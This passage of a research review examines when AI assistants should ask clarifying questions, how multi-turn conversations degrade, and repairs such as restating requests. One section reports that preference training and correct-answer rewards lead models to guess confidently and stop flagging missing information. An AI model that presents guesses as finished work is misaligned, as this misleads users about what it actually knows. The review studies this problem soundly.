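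For this reason, a fixed rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" works badly across different tasks. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by comparing their rule with several simpler ones, including a hand-tuned confidence threshold. One task combined a guessing game about animals, where a right answer scored 1, with diagnosing diseases from records of real consultations, where a right answer scored 10. Other tasks involved choosing flights and shopping from vague instructions. Their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, and it needed no tuning.

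Replies can also be unclear. Some English speakers use "next Thursday" for the coming Thursday and others for the one after. If half of the replies to "Which Thursday?" don't make the week clear, that question raises the chance of being right to only 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%. After subtracting the penalty for asking, it is worth 0.50, so if the assistant can ask only one question, the one about the meeting is now better, at 0.55. Asking both is still best, but its value drops from 0.90 to 0.70. Asking "Thursday the 10th or the 17th?" instead avoids the problem.

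A user's reply can sound clear and still be wrong, for instance if they have mixed up two meetings. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a condition for when to ask about a choice between two possibilities. Always asking and trusting the reply works better than always guessing if the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the replies is lower than the error rate of the assistant's best guess.

### Where the probabilities come from

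In the Sam example the probabilities are given, but a real assistant has to estimate them. Zhang and Choi do it by having the model play both parts. Their method, INTENT-SIM, goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It writes ten replies that a user might give.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The more evenly the replies spread over different groups, the more ambiguous the request.

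For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the replies meant awards won and 20% meant nominations. The spread is intended to distinguish uncertainty about what the user means from uncertainty about the answer. A model may not know the singer's record, and asking the user won't help with that.

Zhang and Choi gave each method a budget of questions and let it choose which requests to spend them on. On factual questions with GPT-3, INTENT-SIM got 17% of the improvement that came from asking about every request when it asked about 10% of them, and 49% when it asked about 30%. Choosing at random would get 10% and 30%. INTENT-SIM was the best of four methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but not by much. Given one request that would benefit from a question and one that wouldn't, it ranked them correctly between 50% and 63% of the time, depending on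 the combination. Those were 2023 models, but with any model the rule for asking is only as good as the probabilities it uses.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' more recent system, REVOIR, has a language model list possible intents, weight them, generate possible replies from the user and score what the assistant could do after each one. On household tasks in which users had unstated preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model specially trained to clarify satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Both the users and the burden of answering questions were simulated, but the result is still good evidence that a model can ask much less without getting worse at working out what the user wants, if it compares the value of asking with the value of acting.

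In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score an assistant by its regret, which is the value it loses compared with a reference strategy. Answering too early and asking a needless question both increase regret.

### Choosing the question

A common way to choose a question is to pick the one that should reduce uncertainty the most. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible meanings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

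- **Entropy:** H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)
- **Expected information gain:** (H before the question) − (the average H after the reply)

The four meanings of the Sam request have an entropy of 1.85 bits. Asking which meeting the user means reduces this by about 0.88 bits on average, to 0.97, while asking which Thursday instead reduces it by about 0.97 bits, to 0.88. The Thursday question reduces it more because its two answers are closer to equally likely (60% and 40%, against 70% and 30% for the meeting question).

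In this case the more informative question is also the more useful one. This changes if some mistakes matter more. Suppose that moving the right meeting to the wrong week still scores 0, but moving the wrong meeting scores −2. If the assistant can ask only one question, the values after its cost are:

| Question | Information gain | Value if all mistakes score 0 | Value if moving the wrong meeting scores −2 |
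|---|---|---|---|
| Which meeting? | 0.88 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Which Thursday? | 0.97 bits | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Asking about Thursday still provides more information, but it leaves a 30% chance of moving the wrong meeting. Entropy doesn't measure how harmful that mistake would be because it depends only on the probabilities.

A question can yield a lot of information without being useful. The assistant could ask whether the user is moving the meeting because of a trip or a deadline. If the two reasons are equally likely, the reply gives a full bit of information about the user, but the assistant would make the same change either way. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a reply has no value as information if it doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its possible actions. Because permission counts, "Shall I notify all eight people?" may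 be worth asking even when the assistant is certain which meeting the user means.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this distinction into a test called Ask2Decide. An agent has to make a plan, but some of the facts it needs are known only to a person it can question. The test sets up the decision as a mathematical problem, and a solver works out exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. The test can therefore measure how useful a question is without relying on a human or a model to judge whether it sounds sensible.

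### What search engines taught about good and bad questions

Search researchers measured the effect of individual clarifying questions before chat models became popular. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) describes Qulac, a dataset built from 198 search topics, such as "dinosaur", and 762 things that people might want to know about them. Paid workers wrote clarifying questions, and others answered them as if they wanted to know one of those things. The researchers then added each question and answer to the search and checked whether the results improved.

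With no question, the top result was relevant 18% of the time. The best available question raised this to 38%, but the worst lowered it to 15%. A model trained to choose questions reached about 27%. Its questions improved the results for 45% of the things people wanted and worsened them for 19%.

Some of the failures came from the search engine rather than the question. One user wanted to know how excessive heat affects dogs. The system asked about caring for a dog in hot weather, and the user replied that they wanted to know what happens when a dog is too hot. The reply was clear, but the search results got much worse, probably because the reply shared too few words with the right pages. A modern language model would be much less likely to have this problem. Another exchange would be just as unhelpful today. The system asked a user looking for Alexian Brothers hospitals about a schedule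 of classes, and the user replied only that they didn't need it.

The 2020 ClariQ competition, described in *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020), split the problem into deciding when to ask and deciding which question to ask. Systems rated each request from 1 (no need to clarify) to 4 (impossible to answer without clarifying), then chose from a bank of questions. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) reports that trained models barely improved on asking nothing when the topics were new to them. The top result was relevant 23% of the time with no question, 21–25% with the questions the models chose, and 43% with the best question available.

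The organisers also wanted questions to be natural. In their example, a user types "Zurich zoo" and the system asks whether they want the opening hours. They don't, so it asks whether they want to know how many elephants there are, and they do. The elephant question is relevant, but users don't want the system to keep guessing until it is right. It would be better to ask, "What would you like to know about the zoo?" An open question is less suitable for the Sam request, where the assistant already knows the four possibilities and the user can pick one.

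Chat models write their own questions, which brings other problems. Zhang and colleagues examined 400 unhelpful questions that ChatGPT asked in the CLAMBER test. Some asked about the wrong thing, some were too vague to answer usefully, and some asked for details the user had already given. When a request lacked a detail such as a place or date, about half the unhelpful questions asked about the wrong thing. A test that only counts clarifying questions would give a model credit for all of these.

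### Answering first

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can ask a question or guess silently. It can also state its assumption, give an answer for each likely meaning, or do something reversible and invite the user to correct it.

Giving several answers works well when they are few and short. For example, an assistant can give both Harry Potter dates in one sentence. Min and colleagues recommend this approach because the user gets a complete answer immediately. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead proposes asking the user which meaning they intended.

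Neither approach suits every question. In AmbigQA's test data, 40% of the questions had two or three answers, which is a manageable list, but 16% had four or more. The assistant also has to get every answer right. AmbigQA includes a specific rewrite of each ambiguous question for each of its meanings. When Su and Cardie gave these rewrites to GPT-4.1, it answered the whole set correctly for only 21% of the ambiguous questions. If a user asks the assistant to move a meeting to Thursday and could mean either of two dates, the assistant can't do both.

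The assistant can, however, move the one-to-one to this Thursday and tell the user exactly what it did. In the Sam example, the user has to reply only if the guess was wrong, which happens in 60% of cases. If each correction reduces the value by 0.05, the same as answering a question, this approach is worth 1 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.97. Asking two separate questions is worth 0.90. Asking the user to confirm the whole guess ("Your one-to-one, to Thursday the 10th?") is worth 0.95, as long as users who say no also say what they meant.

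Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found something similar when they let simulated users easily correct a wrong answer. REVOIR often calculated that asking had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction. This is a serious argument against treating a clarifying question as the ideal response to every ambiguous request.

But the argument depends on users noticing mistakes. The simulated user in that experiment was given the true intent and judged each answer against it. A real user may glance at "Done, moved to Thursday" and close the window without checking. If users miss one mistake in five, acting first in the Sam example falls from 0.97 to 0.86, which is worse than asking two questions. Acting first becomes worse than offering the whole guess as a question once users miss more than about 3.5% of mistakes.

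Mistakes are harder to notice in factual answers. People know which meeting they wanted to move, but someone who asks when a film came out can't tell that "4 November" is the date of the premiere unless the assistant says so. An assistant that gives a provisional answer should therefore always state the meaning it assumed. Even then, a wrong assumption can waste the user's time. An assistant might spend twenty minutes on a report about the wrong country when a question at the start would have taken seconds.

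In their paper on the ClariQ results, Aliannejadi and colleagues argue for asking clarifying questions on the grounds that a conversation, unlike a page of search results, has room for only one answer. This argument is more convincing for speech than for text, where an assistant can easily give two short answers. They also cite research showing that users forgive mistakes they can fix with little effort, but that finding supports giving a provisional answer at least as well as it supports asking a question.

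On balance, a provisional answer is better than asking when it is quick to produce, easy to check and easy to undo. Moving a one-to-one in the user's own calendar meets all three conditions if nobody else gets a notice. Moving a budget review with eight people doesn't, so the assistant should ask first. Even in the easy case, a wrong answer stays in the transcript after the user has corrected it, a drawback that these conditions don't account for.

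## How a model's earlier replies mislead it, and ways to repair that

Suppose the assistant takes "my meeting with Sam" to mean the budget review and moves it to this Thursday, and the user replies, "No, the one-to-one." The user has now made clear which meeting they meant, but the assistant's message about the budget review is still in the transcript. Many conversations fail at this stage, when the user has supplied every detail and the assistant only has to put them together.

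### Four patterns in the transcripts

Laban and Hayashi searched their simulated conversations for habits that went with low scores. The clearest was answering too early. They could compare early and late answers only on code and maths, because on the other four tasks models usually attempted an answer at the first turn. Models scored 30.9 on average when they made their first attempt in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The gap is surprisingly large, given that models that start early get more tries.

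The paper says that every model did better the longer it waited to answer, but in its own figures DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when it first answered 60–80% of the way through the conversation and 50.2 when it first answered in the last 20%. Models may also tend to answer some kinds of request later than others, so the comparison doesn't prove that answering early caused the lower scores.

On code, database queries and summaries, answers also got longer with each revision. A model's first attempt was about as long as its answer to a complete request, but by the end of the conversation its answer was typically 20% to 300% longer than that. Correct answers grew too, with correct Python functions averaging 850 characters in the sharded condition and 668 in the full condition.

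The request for "large stores" in the database task shows how this could happen. If a model guesses that "large" refers to floor area, its query filters stores by area. When the user explains that "large" means stocking more products than the average store, the model may add a second filter and leave the first in place.

Details from the middle of a conversation had less influence than those at either end. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at each turn and the model cites the ones it uses. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. An even spread would give each turn 12.5%. The problem was less severe in stronger models.

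Finally, longer replies went with worse results. The researchers sorted each model's ten runs of the same request by average reply length. The two runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the two with the longest scored 35.6. On code, the scores were 55.3 and 42.5. On the actions task, however, the runs with the shortest replies did worst.

Laban and Hayashi explain the difference by suggesting that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. This is plausible, and the difficulty of the request can't explain the difference, because every comparison is between runs of the same request. But failure may also be partly the cause of longer answers. A conversation ends as soon as the model gets the answer right, so failed runs continue into the later turns, where answers are longest.

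### Errors after the model has asked

A model that asks a question instead of guessing can still misuse the reply. Su and Healey studied this with PACIFIC, a set of conversations about companies' financial tables. In one, the user asks how net sales in a category changed between 2018 and 2019, then asks for the percentage change "in that period". The assistant asks which product category the user means, and the user replies, "Frozen Kefir." The model has to combine that reply with the request for a percentage change in the user's previous message and the years in the message before that. It then has to find sales of 1,434 and 1,617 (in thousands of dollars) in the table and calculate the 12.76% increase.

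Su and Healey trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on example dialogues. Before the training, Llama asked for clarification on about 0.3% of the ambiguous questions and Qwen on about 5%. Afterwards, the rates were about 68% and 71%. But when the models did ask, only 28% of Llama's final answers and 18% of Qwen's were correct. Su and Healey conclude that the main obstacle is now answering after the clarification rather than deciding to ask.

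The 28% and 18% figures make the models look worse at using replies than they were. A model that asked about the wrong thing was told only "irrelevant", so it had to answer without the missing detail. The test still counted this as a failure after clarification.

Both models were also poor at answering the financial questions. When a question was clear and they rightly answered without asking for clarification, their answers were correct only 38% and 36% of the time. If the ambiguous questions were otherwise no harder, the need for clarification lowered Llama's accuracy by about 10 points and Qwen's by about 18, partly because the models chose their clarifying questions badly. The models learned to ask for clarification much faster than they learned to answer. Adding a synthetic turn to each training dialogue raised Llama's overall score from 34% to 38%, and adding more turns helped little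 further.

### Replacing the earlier replies

The patterns that Laban and Hayashi found are correlations. Li and colleagues tested directly whether a model's earlier replies cause it to fail. For each finished sharded conversation, they did the following:

1. They kept all the user's messages exactly as they were.
2. They replaced each of the model's replies, except the last, with the word "Acknowledged."
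3. They had the same model write the last reply again.
4. They scored the new reply and compared it with the original.

Replacing the replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is probably real but small. It closed only about a seventh of the gap between the full and sharded conditions.

This small average combines large effects in both directions. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) into failures. The net gain was 108 successes out of 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points.

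The effect also depended on the task and the model. Scores rose by 0.223 on the actions task but fell by 0.133 on code. Four of the five models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. The tasks may have differed because a half-finished function contains work worth keeping, while a command to a music player is short enough to write afresh, and an old command with a guessed setting gets in the way.

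Replacing the replies also made the transcripts much shorter, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers took 264 conversations and repeated "Acknowledged." until each dummy reply was as long as the original. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long dummy replies and 0.069 with the short ones. So the length of the old replies doesn't explain the effect, although a transcript filled with one repeated word is not a normal one.

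The test may understate the harm that bad replies do, because it also removes good ones. If the assistant had asked how many snowballs Jay needs and the user had answered "60", the edited transcript would contain "Acknowledged." followed by "60", without the question that explains the number.

Li and colleagues then tried replacing one reply at a time and letting the model rewrite all its later replies. They used 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than it did with the complete request. In 63.7% of these, at least one such replacement improved the final score. On average, replacing a reply helped at 31.5% of the positions tested in a conversation, made no difference at 57.6% and hurt at 10.8%. Whether a replacement helped depended very little on how far the reply was from the end of the conversation, so a simple rule such as deleting the oldest replies wouldn't work.

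The 63.7% figure probably overstates how often a single reply was to blame. All 237 conversations had gone badly, so some would have gone better on a second attempt by luck alone, and each got about six attempts. Results varied even at temperature zero. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements two more times, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Rerunning the conversations with nothing replaced would have measured the role of luck, but they report no such control. The same problem affects the 50.9% figure for rescued failures, but not the average gain of 0.027, which covers both successes and failures.

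Earlier replies also cause trouble in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label 150 conversations from WildChat. It labeled about 14% of turns as contaminated by a model's past replies. In one case, the user moved a story to a new location, and the model confused the two locations. The researchers checked only some of the flagged cases by hand.

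*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) makes the general claim that a model is, on average, less likely to be correct when it reads the user's messages and its own earlier replies than when it reads the user's messages alone. Li and colleagues' results support this on average across their five models and six tasks, but not for code or for DeepSeek V3.2. An assistant that deleted all its earlier replies by default would therefore make some conversations worse.

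### Giving the model the whole request again

Another kind of repair repeats what the user has said. Laban and Hayashi tried two versions on code, database queries, actions and maths. In Snowball, each user message restates all the previous details before adding a new one. In Recap, the conversation runs as usual and then a final message lists all the details. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 in the ordinary sharded condition, 65.3 with Snowball and 76.6 with Recap.

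Recap is useful mainly as an experiment, because an assistant talking to a real person can't know which message will be the last. It provides some of the best evidence that an earlier conversation does harm. Its final message gives GPT-4o the same list as the concatenated condition, where the model scored 90.9. The only difference is the conversation before the list, but GPT-4o's score is 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini's is 18 points lower, even though Recap also gives credit for any correct answer earlier in the conversation.

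If the old conversation does harm even after the user has repeated everything, it makes sense to remove it as well as restate the request. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second model, called a mediator, which reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers that request. Another model writes general rules for the mediator by comparing a few failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests. One rule is to collect every number the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies.

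With the mediator, GPT-5.2's average score on the same four tasks rose from 48.5 to 72.6. The paper gives its average on complete requests as 92.7, though the four task scores in the paper's table average 91.05. By either figure, the mediator recovered a little over half of the loss.

Liu and colleagues present the rules as a way to learn how a particular person expresses themselves. The experiment doesn't test this, because the benchmark has no real users with different habits. Their example rules are mostly general advice on consolidating a request.

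Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, restate the request only when the model seems to be in trouble. Their system measures how uncertain the model is about each next word, using the entropy formula from the previous section, and averages this over the reply. If the average jumps by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the system does a reset:

1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single request.
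2. A fresh copy of the model, with no access to the old conversation, answers that request.
3. The conversation continues from the new request and its answer.

Several of these repairs have results for GPT-4o-mini on the same four tasks, with scores averaged over the tasks:

| Repair | Sharded, no repair | Sharded, with repair | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary of the conversation | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 |
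| Mem0, which stores facts and looks them up | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| Snowball | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.8 |
| Recap | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 |
| Mediator | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| ERGO | 50.4 | 84.3 | 86.8 |

The mediator and ERGO, which restate the request and discard the old conversation, did best. Mem0 made little difference, which is unsurprising because the facts were still in the transcript. Summaries can do harm if they leave something out, and on the database task the plain summary lowered the score from 52.5 to 44.9.

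ERGO's result looks almost too good, for two reasons. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without ERGO from Laban and Hayashi's published results instead of running that condition themselves. GPT-4o also scored higher on the database task with ERGO (95.7) than when it received all the pieces in one message (91.7), perhaps partly because a conversation allows extra attempts.

Khalid and colleagues tested whether the timing of the resets matters by comparing ERGO with resets at random moments and resets after every five pieces. They used the small model Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task. On the actions task, ERGO gained 12.5 points, compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for regular ones, and it used fewer resets than either. On the database task, ERGO gained 40 points, compared with 26 for regular resets, but it reset more than twice as often, so its larger gain there may not be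 due to timing.

ERGO has another weakness in conversations where the assistant asks questions. It rewrites the request using only the user's messages, so an answer such as "the budget one" is missing the question that explains it. The mediator reads both sides of the conversation and can turn that answer into a complete instruction.

Users can make the same repair by hand. Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then pasting the result into a new chat. This works for the same reason the mediator does, but the user has to notice that the conversation has gone wrong.

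### Condensing long conversations

Rewriting a long conversation in full at every turn takes a lot of computation. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) have a second model condense the conversation in the background. After every four exchanges, this model rewrites them as one short exchange, keeping the user's exact words where they might matter later and dropping anything irrelevant. It leaves the latest exchange unchanged. A simple rule based on word counts and repeated words blocks the rewriting when the exchanges are too dense with detail to shorten safely. Without that rule, scores on table captions fell by half.

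With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, condensing had these effects on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

| Task | Full history | Condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 81.1% | 86.8% |
| Maths | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| Code | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Database | 77.0% | 79.4% |

These gains are weak evidence that condensing makes answers more accurate. Across all ten datasets in the study, the difference in performance was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). The improvement on the database task is very unlikely to have come from condensing, because the average history there shrank only from 105 tokens to 104. The definite benefit of condensing is a shorter history, with up to 72% removed in conversations of ten exchanges.

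The method also starts too late for many of the requests in Laban and Hayashi's test. The model first reads a condensed history at the sixth exchange, but the snowball problem ends after five. The method is better suited to long conversations that wander. When Singh and colleagues inserted messages that were on topic but irrelevant to the task, performance with the full history dropped by about 8%, and condensing improved it by up to 7 points. A plain summary did worse than their condenser because it often left out user instructions.

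### Finding the wrong turn

All these methods rewrite the history without knowing which part of it is wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to find the mistake. Their system, Loci, keeps a list of what the assistant has concluded from each exchange. When the user rejects a result, Loci estimates the probability that each conclusion is wrong.

Suppose the assistant has asked about both the meeting and the week, and has recorded the answers as "one-to-one" and "this Thursday". It moves that meeting, and the user says this isn't what they wanted. At least one record must be wrong, and three meanings are still possible. Take the starting probabilities from the previous section, and assume that each record has a 90% chance of being right:

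| What the user meant | Starting probability | Wrong records | Chance of those records | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, next Thursday | 0.3 | Week | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.027 | 59% |
| Budget review, this Thursday | 0.2 | Meeting | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.018 | 39% |
| Budget review, next Thursday | 0.1 | Both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.001 | 2% |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.046, gives the new probabilities. The probability that the week is wrong is 59% + 2% = 61%, and the probability that the meeting is wrong is 39% + 2% = 41%. These add up to more than 100% because both could be wrong.

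Loci then checks the most suspicious record. If the probability that it is wrong is low, the assistant carries on. If the probability is high, Loci deletes the record without asking the user. If it is in between, Loci uses a turn to check with the user, for example by asking, "Did you mean this Thursday?"

Morosini and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B had to identify an animal, food, object or place by asking yes-or-no questions. After a wrong guess, the model needed another 8.1 exchanges on average to reach the right answer with Loci, compared with 41.8 if it started over and about 20 if it checked its most recent conclusions first. Depending on the category, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than the best alternative.

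The researchers also asked the same Llama model to find which of its own conclusions were wrong. When both methods checked every suspicious record with the user, Loci needed 41% fewer exchanges than the model's own diagnosis. This may be because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake also affects the model's attempt to find it.

Restarting is a much better option when the user can easily repeat the details. In MultiWOZ, where people ask for things like a cheap hotel in the east of a city, Loci needed 2.6 further exchanges and restarting needed 3.2. Deleting suspicious records without checking them did better still, because one direct question was enough to recover a lost detail.

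Loci needs a complete list of the things the user might want. Such a list is realistic for two meetings and two Thursdays, or for hotels in a database, but not for a request to write a report. Loci also assumes that the user's goal stays the same. If the user has changed their mind, it will look for a misunderstanding that never happened.

### Whether better models could close the gap themselves

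Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone. They divide the model's task into working out what the user wants and carrying it out:

- **Chance of a reply, given the conversation** = the sum, over all possible intents, of (the chance of that reply if the model knew the intent) × (the chance that the model gives to that intent after reading the conversation)

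A more capable model is better at carrying out a known intent, but Liu and colleagues argue that any model is limited in how well it can infer intent, because users leave out details that can't be recovered from the transcript. The model can only assume that this user wants what most users want, and a larger model will make the same assumption with more confidence.

The argument is correct for the early turns, because no model can know that Jay's snowballs are melting when the user has asked only how long he needs to get ready. It is also correct for users who never supply a detail, like many of the annotators in Chang and colleagues' experiment. But it can't explain the low scores in this benchmark, because the user has revealed every piece of the request by the last turn, and models that receive the same pieces as a list keep about 95% of their full score.

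Liu and colleagues note that the model usually has the raw facts, and their results with a mediator show that those facts are enough. The mediator is a second model that rewrites the transcript using some general rules and no extra information about the request, and it raises GPT-5.2's score by 24 points. If a second model can recover the request from the transcript, the assistant could in principle learn to do so too.

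The paper also seems to misread Laban and Hayashi's results table when it claims, as evidence, that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance. The table's last column, which runs from 50.5 to 66.1, gives the percentage of the full score that each model kept. The average loss was 39%.

Greater capability has not removed the problem so far. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 lost about 44 points, while the much older GPT-4o-mini lost 33. This gives good reason to doubt that the gap will disappear just because models get better at handling complete requests, but it doesn't show that training aimed at the problem would fail.

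## How training favours an immediate answer, and how it can reward clarifying

The ten models that Su and Cardie tested typically answered directly more than 95% of the time, even when they could recognize that a question was ambiguous. Much of this habit probably comes from how developers reward replies during training. In human preference training, the Sam request might go like this:

1. A rater reads "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday" and two possible replies. One reports that the budget review is now on Thursday, and the other asks which meeting the user means.
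2. The rater didn't write the request and doesn't know which meeting is right, so the guess doesn't look like a mistake. It looks like a finished job, while the question looks like a delay.
3. The rater picks the guess. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which learns to predict what raters prefer.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the chat model more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly, which in cases like this are full answers.

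The clarifying question helps only two messages later, when the user has replied and the assistant has moved the right meeting. The rater never sees that message. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) make the more general point in *CollabLLM* that picking the best reply at each turn doesn't necessarily produce the best conversation.

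Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without raters. For maths and code, developers often use a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A clarifying question therefore earns 0, while a guess may earn 1. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard training of this kind could reduce models' refusal rate on unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems.

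In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in conversations. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on requests split into pieces and rewarded only correct final answers. When a piece was missing, the model recognized that it lacked information in 23.0% of conversations before the training and 17.4% afterwards.

### How strong the evidence is

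The most direct evidence on human preference training comes from Shaikh and colleagues' study comparing GPT-3.5 with human teachers, emotional supporters and fundraisers. They also trained the open model Mistral 7B in two stages and tested ten saved copies from each. The first stage, in which the model imitated example replies, had no clear effect on whether it asked clarifying questions at the same points in a conversation as human supporters did. The more preference training the model received in the second stage, the less the timing of its questions matched the humans' (a correlation of −0.78). In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, against 18.4% of the rejected ones.

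But clarifying questions didn't become rarer in this experiment; only their timing got worse. They made up 0.47% of the model's messages before preference training and 0.93% after it, a difference within the margin of error. The preference data was also synthetic, so it doesn't show how human raters behave. To address this, Shaikh and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. In those, clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments became modestly rarer, by 7% or 12% on average depending on the training method.

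Later papers repeat the finding without adding to it. For example, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri et al., 2024) says that preference training can make models ask fewer follow-up questions, but it cites this same experiment.

Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to choose among clarifying questions. They then trained three chat models on its choices. One model's answers improved, and the other two barely changed. This suggests that single-reply comparisons are a poor guide to which question is useful. It doesn't show that the reward model would have scored an answer above a question, because every candidate was a question.

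Wu and colleagues published only one case comparing a clarifying question with an immediate answer. A user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply supplied a complete program based on wrong guesses, and another asked about the details. A language model scored each reply for immediate helpfulness and rated the wrong program higher.

The explanation is therefore plausible and fits the few relevant experiments, but none of them measures how much single-reply comparisons contribute to models' tendency not to ask. Training can also make a model ask too many questions, as GPT-5.2's behaviour on long tasks suggests.

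### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

If the benefit of a question appears later in the conversation, training can account for it by scoring what happens after the question. Two earlier papers, both from 2024, partly took this approach. Andukuri and colleagues simulated conversations and trained their model on the questions that worked best. Chen and colleagues used a method they call contrastive self-training, which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies so that it recognizes an ambiguous request and asks about it.

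Zhang and colleagues changed the preference labels themselves. For each factual question in their training data, they had a list of answers that different people expected, and they treated each answer as belonging to a separate user. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions, and a second model writes one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a simulated user replies on behalf of every user on the list.
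3. A model reads each reply and gives a final answer.
4. The score of a clarifying question is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The score of the direct answer is the share who expected that answer from the start.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring response in each pair. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

With the probabilities used earlier for the Sam request, these labels would favour "Which Thursday?" over both "Which meeting?" and an immediate guess. A rater who saw only the first reply couldn't have known this.

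Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. The scores measure, out of 100, how well the final answers matched the expected ones:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with the single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
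| Always asks, trained on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Looking ahead to the final answer clearly helped the models choose better clarifying questions, but it did much less to teach them when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time. In 53.7% of cases, its choice matched the human label of whether the original question was ambiguous. Asking at random equally often would have matched in 52.1%.

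Some of the gain from asking may also be artificial, because the simulated user had been told the expected answer, which real people asking a factual question usually don't know. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer word for word, but other replies could still give a strong hint. On questions with only one expected answer, always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3, although there was nothing to clarify. The researchers take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but hints from the simulated user may explain some of the increase.

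### CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer conversations about writing, coding and maths. They score a reply by what it is likely to lead to:

- **Multi-turn reward:** MR(m | h, g) = the average of R(h + m + f | g) over simulated continuations f
- **Conversation score:** R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply being scored, and g is the user's hidden goal. The task score measures the final result, for example by running the finished program. The middle term is a penalty that grows with the total amount the user has to read and write, at a rate set by λ, up to a maximum of 1. The judge is a language model that rates how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1.

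In the case of the text-splitting program, one training step with this reward works like this:

1. The model writes two replies to the same request. Reply A is a complete program that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never asked for. Reply B asks how to split the text and handle errors.
2. A simulated user who knows the goal continues the conversation from each reply for up to a fixed number of turns, several times over.
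3. The software scores each whole conversation with R and averages the scores for each reply.
4. Training makes the reply with the higher average more likely.

If the software scores only the immediate result, both replies get a task score of zero, because A is wrong and B contains no program. With a window of two or three turns, B scores much higher, because the user's reply to it leads to a correct program, while after A the assistant never fully recovers from its early guesses.

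The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. They compared it with the original model and with the original model under instructions to ask questions:

| Task | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
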